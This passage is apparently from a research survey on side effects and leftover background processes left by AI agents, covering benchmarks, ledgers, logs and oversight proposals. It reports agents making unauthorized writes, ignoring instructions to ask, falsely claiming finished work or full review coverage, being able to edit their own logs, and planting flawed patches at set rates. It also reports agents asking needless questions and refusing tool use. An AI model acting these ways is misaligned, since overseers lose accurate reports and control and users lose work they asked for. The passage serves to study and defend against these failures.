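| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the large-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates stayed close to their targets. When Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while the rate under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well over. In a text adventure with labels for unethical acts, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an agent with no penalty. The agent with the 15% target earned about as much reward as the one with no penalty.

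The gain in solved issues is less convincing. At the 5% target, the system solved 2.3 percentage points more issues than the small-effort patch alone, but flawed patches counted as solutions if they passed the project's tests. The main comparison also leaves out a policy of always choosing the medium-effort patch, which never contained a planted flaw either.

The system assumes that someone reports the loss, but with leftover processes that report could come late. Overman and Bayati show that if every report arrives within *D* actions, the bound over *n* actions rises by *D*/*n*. Suppose an agent performs 50 tasks a day and its owner learns about endless jobs only when the disk fills after 40 days. *D* is then 2,000, and the agent would have to complete 200,000 tasks, about 11 years' work, before the delay added less than one percentage point to the bound. If a program checked for leftovers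 every day, *D* would be 50 and the agent would reach that level after 100 days. Both figures are worst cases.

The overseers could avoid much of the delay by judging a command before it runs. A model that reads `while true` in a proposed command can predict that the loop will still be running next month, which comparing the machine just before and just after the command would not show. Overman and Bayati did not test such commands. They note that the system controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare disasters, so an owner would still want a hard limit on anything as expensive as the DN42 agent's machines.

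### The case against impact measures in open settings

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) argues that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments, because they depend on observing states, and advanced agents will act in settings that nobody can fully observe. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences one step longer.

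An agent can always count its own actions, so this limit avoids the problem of hidden states. But Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other global catastrophes, and the proposal doesn't suit leftover processes well. Osogami treats each action as harmless on its own because developers can identify and exclude the dangerous ones. Adding one line to a crontab is a single action, but the job it creates can run thousands of times after the agent has reached its limit.

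*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, finds that researchers still have trouble even defining low impact. It also warns against studying settings so simple that the hard parts disappear. Gridworlds can be too simple in this way for studying leftover processes. Episodes in *Conservative Agency* lasted at most 20 steps and the agent was present throughout, so no process could keep running after the agent was gone.

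The best opposing evidence is SafeLife, where a single test goal reduced side effects in a world with billions of states. But SafeLife's agents trained for five million steps or more in a simulator, and the results in the table come from their training environments. An agent working on somebody's computer may get only one attempt. Overman and Bayati's system needs neither such training nor a complete description of the world, but it can learn only from failures that somebody detects, and a job left running on a remote service may not be recognized as a failure until the bill arrives.

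## Testing and instructing agents to avoid side effects

Most tests of agents check only whether the work got done. The agent works until it reports that it has finished, and it passes if a program finds the requested result. An agent would pass even if it edited an unrelated record while answering a customer's email, or left a loop running after fixing a program. Two benchmarks from late 2026 also check for changes nobody asked for.

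### Unauthorized writes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which gives agents ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes that the request authorizes. A scoring program goes through the agent's tool calls, collects every successful write (a call that changes something), and works out

unauthorized writes = writes made − (writes the request authorizes + bookkeeping)

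The only bookkeeping the program allows is marking an email as read when the agent has also replied to it, moved it or otherwise dealt with it. The program then replays the writes on a copy of the starting data to check whether the agent met the goal.

In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a timeout. The reply is the only write the request authorizes. The ticket system also has an open ticket about the same fault, and four of the 11 models tested added a comment to it. A test that checked only for the reply would have missed these comments.

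Each of the 201 tasks contains a similar trap, such as a look-alike email or a meeting with outside guests. Each model attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. In half of those runs, the write was visible to someone outside the workspace.

Among the runs scored as meeting the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write, but this figure overstates how often agents complete a task and also make an unauthorized write. In 45 tasks the request is ambiguous, for example when a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and Alice has sent two. The agent should ask which one, so any write counts as unauthorized. These tasks have no goal to check, and the program automatically marks the goal as met. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that were scored as successful but included an unauthorized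 write. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included one.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they overstepped.

| Model | Goal met | Unauthorized writes | Wrote before asking, in ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% |
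| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Ash and Flux used Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Every model had instructions to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, so the last column shows how often they ignored that instruction or missed the ambiguity.

People do not always agree on what a request authorizes. Three reviewers judged 106 writes and reached a clear majority on 78. The majority agreed with the scoring program on 72 of those. In the other six, the program flagged a write that the reviewers would have allowed.

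To detect leftover processes, SABench's definition would also need to include how long an effect lasts. SABench records only the tool, the action, the target, the changed fields and whether the write reaches an outsider. The non-owner had asked Ash for monitoring, so starting a monitor would count as authorized, however long it ran. If the permission included an end time, such as "check `report.csv` until six o'clock", a process still running at seven would be unauthorized.

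### Completing a task and causing harm

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents with two hidden programs for each task. One checks whether the agent did the work, and the other checks for one particular harm. In one example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, and that can be run repeatedly without appending the same text twice. The agent's script prevents duplicates by emptying the source file after copying it, so it passes the task test but erases a file that the user never asked to change.

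| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which an agent had already caused harm, so the 37% average doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work. They began with 200 harmless shell tasks and had a model reword each one slightly, so that a careless reading could lead to damage. An agent then attempted the new version. If the agent failed to complete the task or didn't cause the harm, the model reworded the task again, up to five times. This produced 1,046 tasks. The two models used for rewording then rated them all, and the 150 highest-rated tasks became the benchmark.

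Even during this search, the first rewording led to a harmful success in only 16% or 21% of cases, depending on which model did the rewording. Those rewordings were also attempts to cause harm, so the rate for ordinary requests could be much lower.

The benchmark is better evidence that stronger models still fall into traps found with weaker ones. None of the four agents in the table was used to build it, and all are stronger than the models that were. Some of the traps may be unfair, since human reviewers accepted only 21 of 25 sampled tasks as valid. But each task checks for only one harm, so an agent could pass while doing other damage.

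### What the next agent does with leftovers

Leftovers can also mislead the next agent that works on the same machine. To measure the effect of unfinished work, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete but hidden tests still failed. They then gave a new agent the same request and the files or machine that the earlier agent had left, without mentioning the earlier attempt.

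All five agents tested did worse when continuing earlier work than when starting the same tasks from scratch. On tasks in code repositories, success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. GLM-5.3-Flash dropped from 68.9% to 15.4%, while GPT-6 Sol, the best at continuing earlier work, dropped from 65.6% to 33.5%. On tasks involving a whole machine, success rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

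The new agents always looked at the inherited code changes, but none discarded them and started again. In failed runs, they kept 86% to 99% of the lines the earlier agent had written. In one such run, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file, reporting, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The same model passed all 11 of the failing hidden tests when it started from scratch.

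These leftovers were failed attempts at the same task, although some machines also had running copies of QEMU, a computer emulator. A forgotten monitoring process might keep running across many sessions for a similar reason, because each new agent that finds it assumes it belongs there. The *SWE-Residual* experiments did not test whether this happens.

Agents also struggle to clean up when told to. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that 34 Python projects had deleted and put it back into newer versions, where it made tests fail. Agents had to remove the old code without breaking anything else. An average task involved 257 lines in about 16 files. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the 200 tasks, though it deleted an average of 76% of the obsolete lines. Where a project still had passing tests, agents broke at least one of them in about one run in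 seven.

Yuan and colleagues then gave three models a general request to repair the project, without mentioning cleanup. The share of obsolete lines they deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, but they fixed nearly as many failing tests. An agent asked to deal with a full disk might similarly delete the log but leave the process that writes it running.

### Why checking at the end is too early

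None of these scoring methods would reliably find an endless process. SABench examines tool calls, and VeriHarm-Bench inspects the machine as soon as the agent finishes. RepoClean copies the agent's code changes into a new container and tests them there, so a process left in the old container cannot affect the score. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a system that generates terminal tasks and their tests. Under the system's rules, a test may check processes only when the task instructions require a process.

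Checking for running processes right after the agent replies to the request about `report.csv` would not distinguish the one-hour script from the endless loop, because each appears as one running process. The test has to wait more than an hour to tell them apart.

Some tests keep monitoring a process after a tool call ends. In one check from *AuthorityLens* (2026), a worker process must signal at least twice more that it is running after the call has finished and clean-up has run, then exit by itself. *RECEIPT* (2026) compares what happens to the commands agents launch with what the agents report. In one comparison, a command started with `nohup` ran to completion after the session ended, while an ordinary command died 10 to 14 seconds into its 100-second run. The agent reported both as "still running".

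The commands in these examples end by themselves, and the *AuthorityLens* check requires the process to survive. These examples show that a tester can keep tracking a process after the agent replies, but they don't measure how often agents start processes that never end.

### A test that waits for a day

A test for leftovers could use the request about `report.csv`. The tester would set up a new machine and record its running processes, scheduled jobs and disk usage. The tester would then give the agent the request without mentioning the wait that follows, and the agent would do the work and end its session as usual. After leaving the machine running for 24 hours, the tester would take the same measurements again. A second machine with no agent would show how much the system's own logs grow in a day.

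The table shows the results this test would give for four ways of handling the request. The last one uses the earlier example of a job whose copies double in number every hour, each taking 10 megabytes, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of free memory.

| What the agent started | Just after its reply | Two hours later | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour script | 1 process | nothing | nothing |
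| Endless loop | 1 process | 1 process, 0.3 MB log | 1 process, 3.5 MB log |
| Crontab line that runs every minute | 1 job | 1 job, 120 runs | 1 job, 1,440 runs |
| Job that doubles every hour | 1 process | 4 processes | out of memory since hour 11 |

A simple count of leftover processes would penalize an agent for leaving a web server running when the user wanted one. The test therefore needs three versions of the request: one that gives an end time, one that doesn't, and one for a service meant to keep running. An agent that shuts everything down before replying would score well on the count but fail the third version.

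The tester would also need a simulated cloud account to count rented machines. Otherwise, the tester could miss an agent that leaves its own computer clean but runs up a bill like the DN42 operator's. Running the test with and without the harness's automatic clean-up would show how much of a good result comes from the model.

The number of runs matters because leftovers may be uncommon. If an agent leaves something behind 5% of the time, the chance of finding no leftovers is 60% with ten runs and 4.6% with 60. Running 60 machines for a day takes 1,440 machine-hours, which would cost about $29 at two cents an hour. Waiting requires no model calls unless the agent has scheduled some, and the test should count those too.

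A day is long enough for a nightly job to run once, but the tester would have to wait about a week to see whether its files accumulate.

### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also give models written rules about side effects. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) requires an assistant working autonomously to have an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects (including time and money spent) are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields such as `latest_time` and `max_cost`. In one example, an assistant about to book a business trip proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours.

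Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant "ceases actions until a new scope is confirmed". This is close to a lease, but it applies to the assistant's actions, and OpenAI does not specify whether those include a shell loop the assistant started earlier. OpenAI extends the scope to sub-agents and third parties, but a shell loop is neither. An assistant could therefore stop on time and leave the loop running. OpenAI could address this by requiring everything the assistant starts to end with the scope, unless the user has agreed that it should continue.

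Within its scope, the assistant should keep side effects to a minimum and avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes". It should prefer actions it can easily reverse itself, and document irreversible ones in case someone shuts it down partway through. Examples of side effects include purchases, emails, deleted files and the cost of generating text, but not background processes or scheduled jobs, so a model would have to apply the general principle to those.

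The rules on resources are stricter. An assistant must not accumulate computing power, data or credentials as a goal of its own, and it needs explicit permission to acquire resources for a task. The permission rule is more relevant to accidents, because an agent following it would have asked before renting five large machines to scan DN42, unless its operator had already authorized that.

OpenAI also warns against asking so often that users approve everything out of habit. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it wants models doing agent work to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

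Models may not follow written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI continues to revise. The waiting test could be a useful addition. It would also check whether models follow another of OpenAI's rules, that an assistant should treat side effects as real even when it suspects it is in a test.

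### Asking first

A short instruction can reduce unauthorized writes considerably, but agents then leave more work unfinished. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a trial of two extra instructions on 115 of the SABench tasks. The confirmation instruction told agents to stop and ask before any write that would reach an outsider or change something the user had not named. The preview instruction told them to list every intended write before making any.

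| Model | Instruction | Unauthorized writes | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none added | 18.3% | 95.7% |
| | confirmation | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| | preview | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none added | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| | confirmation | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| | preview | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | none added | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| | confirmation | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| | preview | 13.0% | 95.7% |

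The confirmation instruction cut unauthorized writes by 52% to 71%. The preview had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. For that model, the preview reduced the share of work completed by less than two percentage points.

Asking for confirmation reduces task completion more than it appears to in the table. The 45 ambiguous tasks in this trial always count as having met their goal, so all the losses came from the 70 clear ones. GPT-5.4 completed 65 of those without the extra instruction and 46 with it. However, SABench does not continue the conversation after an agent asks a question. A real user could answer, and the agent might then finish the job, so some of these losses are delays.

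Models differ in how often they ask unnecessary questions. On SABench's clear tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question and did nothing else in 17.3% of runs, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was the highest of any model, though it also had the fewest unauthorized writes overall. For someone who gives an agent 50 clear requests a day, these rates would mean about nine needless questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from Gemini 3 Flash.

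An agent can often avoid asking the user about lasting state by choosing an end time and telling the user what it is. An owner could add this instruction: "If you start anything that will keep running after you reply, set an end time and say what it is." An agent asked to watch `report.csv` might then reply that it will check until six o'clock and can continue if needed, so the user has to respond only if that is too short. Running the waiting test with and without this instruction would show whether it works.

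### Training small models to confirm

Training can make agents more reliably careful, but this may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 21,000 examples. Some of these showed an office assistant that asked before deleting anything or sending an email. On 498 new tasks with the same office tools, the untrained model took 94 such actions without asking. After training it took none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

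They then tested the model on an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. Across 547 tasks, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation seven times. Two trained versions did so 24 and 37 times, though they completed more tasks overall. Some also paid a second time when the user objected to the wording of their answer. The trained models had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools, but not before irreversible actions in general. Adding a description of each tool's effects, and varying the tool names during training, only reduced the 24 cases to 19.

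Attempts to teach more restraint had mixed results. One attempt trained models on examples in which the assistant declined a request because it lacked the right tool. After this training, Qwen3-4B made 42 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in the shop, up from 24. The same kind of training cut the tool calls of Falcon3-3B, another small model, from 6.2 per shop task to 0.01. Falcon3-3B no longer broke any safety rules, but its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%, a drop that a test counting only side effects would have missed.

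Adding examples of mistakes to avoid worked no better than using examples of good behaviour alone. The examples of good behaviour changed "exactly the behaviour" they showed, and sometimes little else. To teach an agent to limit background work, developers would therefore probably need examples that set end times in many different shells, schedulers and cloud services. These experiments used models with four billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may generalize better.

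## Recording and reporting what an agent leaves running

The overnight test for leftovers compares a machine before and after an agent has used it. An owner can make the same comparison on a computer used for everyday work, then check the result against the agent's report of what it left behind. The comparison only finds jobs, but people need to know a job exists before they can stop, renew or undo it.

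### Comparing the machine before and after

An inventory is a list of everything on a machine that runs, recurs or grows. A script outside the agent takes one just before the task and another after the session ends. On Linux, the inventory could cover the following.

| What to list | Where to find it | What identifies each item |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | `ps -eo pid,lstart,user,args` | PID and start time |
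| Listening ports | `ss -ltnup` | port number and program |
| Scheduled jobs | crontabs, systemd timers, the harness's scheduler | the full line or job ID |
| Services | `systemctl list-unit-files` | service name |
| Files | the folders the agent can write to | path and size |
| Cloud resources | the provider's list, filtered by the agent's tag | resource ID |

A listening port is a numbered address where a program waits for network connections, so a new one usually means the agent has left a server running. File sizes need a third reading, perhaps ten minutes after the second, to show whether a new log is still growing. In ten minutes, `watch.log` would grow by about 24 kilobytes.

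The script then compares the two inventories with a list of what the agent declared:

undeclared = (after − before) − declared

missing = declared − after

Suppose a user asks for a web app with nightly backups. The agent declares a web server on port 8000 and a backup job at 2 a.m. The script finds the server but not the backup job. It also finds an undeclared shell loop that restarts the server whenever a file changes.

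The owner may eventually notice an undeclared loop because it uses resources. A missing backup uses no resources and produces no errors, so monitoring the machine would reveal it only if the results could be compared with what the agent declared. Li and colleagues call such an operation "claimed but not performed", a state that no operating system mechanism has to handle.

The script should also report anything that has disappeared since the first inventory. An agent that needed port 8000 may have stopped somebody else's server to free it.

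The best time to ask for the declaration is probably at the end of the task. In tests described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents included a required report in their final reply 99.0% of the time. For two kinds of status report due during the task, the rates were 43.7% and 57.4%.

### What snapshots miss

Two snapshots can miss a process that starts and ends between them. Li and colleagues sampled the process table frequently during their experiments and still missed one of 15 short-lived helper processes. Such a process matters if it leaves something behind. For example, the command that adds a crontab line finishes in a fraction of a second, so the inventory shows the new line but not which program wrote it.

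A local inventory also leaves out sent emails and changes to other people's databases, and it finds rented machines only if it queries the right cloud account. On a shared computer, it includes things the agent didn't create. If two agents work at the same time and each leaves three jobs running, the before-and-after comparison for each shows six.

Tracing fills some of these gaps by recording each item as the agent creates it. The harness can log every tool call, the Linux kernel can log every program that starts, and cloud providers log requests to create resources. A large test suite may start thousands of programs, so the owner needs the inventory to find which ones are still running and the trace to find where they came from.

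If everything an agent creates is labeled, the owner can tell which agent made it without searching the trace. The simplest way to do this is to give each agent its own user account. Its processes and files then carry that account's name, and `crontab -u agent -l` lists its cron jobs. This doesn't work for anything an agent creates as administrator, as some agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues had the rights to do, because those things belong to the administrator's account. For cloud resources, the owner can require a tag, and AWS can reject untagged requests to rent a machine.

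### A ledger entry for Ash's two scripts

An inventory can show that a loop is running but not whether anyone still wants it. A ledger adds that information by recording, outside the agent, the lasting state the agent has created. Ash started two endless scripts when a non-owner asked it to keep a timestamp fresh, and a ledger entry for them might look like this.

| Field | Updater script | Monitor script |
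|---|---|---|
| What it is | a shell loop that writes the time into `HEARTBEAT.md` | a shell loop that checks whether that time is recent |
| Who asked | a non-owner, on Discord | the same non-owner |
| Why | to record when Ash last checked | to notice if the timestamp becomes stale |
| Expected growth | none if each new time replaces the old one | unknown, depends on whether it keeps a log |
| Stopping condition | none | none |
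| Expiry | none | none |
| How to remove it | stop it second, then delete the timestamp | stop it first |

Shapira and colleagues do not report the scripts' PIDs, how often they ran or how much they wrote. A working ledger would include these details, along with each script's start time and the session that created it.

Neither script had a stopping condition or an expiry, and filling in the entry would have exposed this before either ran. A harness could refuse to start a background command until the agent supplies at least one of the two. The entry also records the order of removal, which matters because if the owner stopped the updater first, the monitor would find a stale timestamp and might raise an alarm.

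Ash's message "Setup Complete!" answered the person who had made the request. The owner, whose server was running the scripts, should have received something like this:

> A Discord user who does not manage this server asked me to watch `HEARTBEAT.md`, so I started two background scripts, one that writes the time into the file and one that checks that the time is recent. Neither would have stopped on its own, so I have set both to end at 18:00 tomorrow. I have not measured how much processor time or disk space they use. You can reply "stop" to end them now or "keep" to choose a later date.

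The last sentence is true only if Ash has set that limit, for example by starting the scripts in a systemd scope with a maximum running time.

### When the agent's report is wrong

Ash's report was accurate in what it said, since both scripts were running. Elsewhere in the study, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. In some cases, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

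False reports are common even when nobody is trying to provoke them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report what it had reviewed. The researchers compared the agent's final response with the record of its tool calls, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file.

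Even by that lenient measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap. The table shows results for five of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
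| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Models fail in different ways, so an owner has to check for both omissions and false claims. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed full coverage but usually didn't mention what it had skipped, while Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, often incorrectly. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

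Reports from everyday work are better but still unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went further than the agent's records supported. In a separate set of cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

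No agent in these experiments was asked to report background processes. The closest evidence is in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, where researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step was still unfinished. An agent that hands work to a scheduler or background script is in a similar position and may well report the work as done.

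A second model is a weak check on an agent's report if it relies on the wrong signs of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), model judges tried to detect false claims of success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. They scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a detector that used the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95.

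A model can do much better if it checks each claim against the records. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector does this using a list of common problems. It scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points more than the same model given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But FaithDetector uses only records from before the report, so detecting a script that crashes an hour later would still require a fresh inventory.

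### A record the agent cannot rewrite

Checks like these need a reliable record, which is usually the agent's transcript. Li and colleagues point out that agents write their own transcripts to files that their tools can change. The kernel writes an operating system's audit log, and the audited program does not control the kernel. Shapira and colleagues note that the agent in OpenClaw could modify any of its daily logs, even though these were supposed to be append-only, meaning that the agent could add entries but not alter earlier ones.

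Even an honest agent can erase the record of what it left running while the processes continue. It might shorten a log to save space, overwrite it by mistake, or delete it while clearing a full disk.

Li and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent and linking each action to the input that caused it. The harness could send each call to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent edit old ones. For Ash's scripts, the log would connect two shell commands to one Discord message.

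A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the text does. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, entry<sub>*n*</sub>)

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the fingerprints, so the owner has to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else.

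The log records the command that starts a script but not everything the script does afterwards, so it cannot replace the inventory. The log also needs its own retention limit, because at 10,000 tool calls a day and 2 kilobytes per entry, it would reach 7.3 gigabytes in a year.

### What Terraform, Kubernetes and cloud tags already do

System administrators had to keep track of leftovers long before language-model agents existed. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written configuration, keeps a state file with the ID of each resource it manages. Before making changes, it compares the configuration, the state file and the real resources, then lists the differences. Applying an unchanged configuration a second time normally creates nothing new, whereas the DN42 agent created duplicates each time it reapplied its template. But if the state file is lost, Terraform has no record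 of the resources and may try to create them again.

Kubernetes stores ownership on the objects themselves. A Job created by a CronJob carries an owner reference to that CronJob, and the containers' records refer to the Job. When someone deletes the CronJob, a garbage collector normally deletes its Jobs and their containers too, but that person can choose to keep them.

Cloud tags are text labels such as `created-by=ash`. An owner can search for a tag or group costs by it, but a tag does not delete anything.

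| Method | What it records | How it helps with clean-up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform state file | resources Terraform manages | one command removes them all | anything created another way |
| Kubernetes owner reference | which object owns which | removes dependants with their owner | anything outside Kubernetes |
| Cloud tag | whatever the creator writes | finds resources for a person or script to remove | untagged resources |

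The Kubernetes rule would suit most of an agent's temporary work. A harness could make the session the owner of every background process and end them all with the session, except those the agent had recorded in the ledger as meant to continue, such as a web server. Forgotten loops would then stop by default. Rented machines would still need tags and a separate clean-up program.

### Proposals for agent identifiers and logs

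A tag like `created-by=ash` works within one cloud account, but it means little to another company that receives an agent's requests. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID combines a unique string with other information, such as earlier incidents or the other instances that this one has created. It is meant partly to show whom to contact when a system malfunctions and someone needs to shut it down. Existing access tokens usually identify only a user or a device, and cannot link an agent's activity across services.

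The most useful part of the proposal for leftovers is that an ID could remain available after the instance has ended. A session ID alone would not be enough, because an assistant like Ash can go through dozens of sessions in a day. A ledger should record both the session and the longer-lived agent it belonged to. It would also have to cover ordinary programs such as shell loops, which are not AI systems and would not get IDs.

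In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest real-time monitoring and activity logs, including records of how long an agent has been running and how much computing power it has used. These records could help people decide when to limit the agent's lifetime. The logs may need to be kept long after the agent stops, because its effects can be delayed or another agent can continue its work. Chan and colleagues also warn that there is no established way to tell when an agent has created another agent, which would leave gaps in any record of who started what.

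*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers and logs as part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agent. The paper compares these systems with traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. One proposal, identity binding, links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held accountable. Another, rollback, is a standard way to ask a bank, shop or other service to undo an agent's action.

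Rollback would be useful even if only a few services offered it, unlike an identifier, which helps only where other parties recognize it. But services may resist it. A shop, for example, cannot plan its stock if agents' orders keep being reversed. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping users careful by charging them an insurance premium or part of the cost of each reversal.

There is little evidence so far about how these designs work in practice. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to say whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale.

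### What current products show their users

Today's agents keep partial records of what they leave running. In Claude Code, a user can ask for a list of scheduled tasks and cancel any of them. Each task has an eight-character ID, and recent versions show when it will next run. When Claude Code chooses the interval for a repeating prompt, it prints its reason for the delay after each run. But if a user detaches from a background session with Ctrl+C, a waiting loop keeps running unless the user presses Esc before detaching.

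According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI TUI Mastery* (2026), the `/ps` command in Codex CLI shows background terminals and their recent output. Another command, `/stop`, cancels all the terminals at once.

OpenClaw had something closer to a full ledger but has since removed it. The commands documented in OpenClaw's *CLI commands* could list background tasks, show or cancel one, and search for records that were stale, lost or inconsistent. According to a user guide, digitalknk's *Task Tracking Prompt*, the ledger recorded scheduled runs and the launch of other agents, but not ordinary chat turns. It might therefore have missed the scripts Ash started from the shell during a conversation.

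According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, each scheduled job now keeps its own history, and other kinds of background work have their own controls. OpenClaw has also dropped an experiment that inferred follow-up tasks from conversations, so a reminder now needs an explicit job. These changes make it easier to tell who asked for a job, but an owner has to look in several places to find everything an agent is running.

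Product lists also tend to cover only what an agent started through the product's own tools. If an agent edits the crontab from the shell or rents a machine, the new job or machine may not appear on any of these lists. Some schedulers could collect more information when they create a job. For example, Snowflake's scheduler for its coding agent lets the user choose an end date or a number of runs, but the default is "Never".

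### Privacy and too many alerts

A complete record of what an agent did also reveals details of its user's life or work. Commands can contain passwords, file names can reveal a medical condition, and the reason recorded for a job may quote a private message. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that companies or governments could use such logs for surveillance. They recommend limiting the detail and number of records each person can see. For instance, an investigator might see only totals at first and need a good reason to see a named user's log.

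A ledger can contain much less information than a full log. An administrator needs to know, for example, that a job belongs to the sales team, makes 288 model calls a day and expires on Friday. The conversation that led to the job can stay in a restricted log with a shorter retention period. The ledger still has to contain enough information to remove the job after that log is deleted.

Too much reporting can hide a problem as effectively as too little. Chan and colleagues note that people may ignore warnings that come too often or are hard to understand. Suppose an agent runs 40 sessions a day and the inventory reports five changes after each. If two of those 200 changes are forgotten jobs, the owner has to read 99 harmless alerts for every useful one.

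Most of these changes will be finished files and processes that are about to exit. The script could wait an hour, then report only undeclared items that are still running, due to run again or growing. It could send an immediate alert for anything likely to fill the disk or use up the budget within a week, and put the rest in a weekly list. It should also send an immediate alert if a declared backup or security monitor is missing.

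Automatic clean-up needs a record too, or owners will not know why a process disappeared. Muku's MemMux, which can suspend or kill agents when memory runs short, logs the reason and evidence for each decision.

### When the person responsible leaves

A job can keep running after the session that created it has ended and the person who wanted it has moved to other work. Pan's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a weekly reminder to check a connection between two systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the connection. The job still runs every Tuesday with an access key that no longer works, tries to post to a closed channel, and is charged to a budget that nobody reviews.

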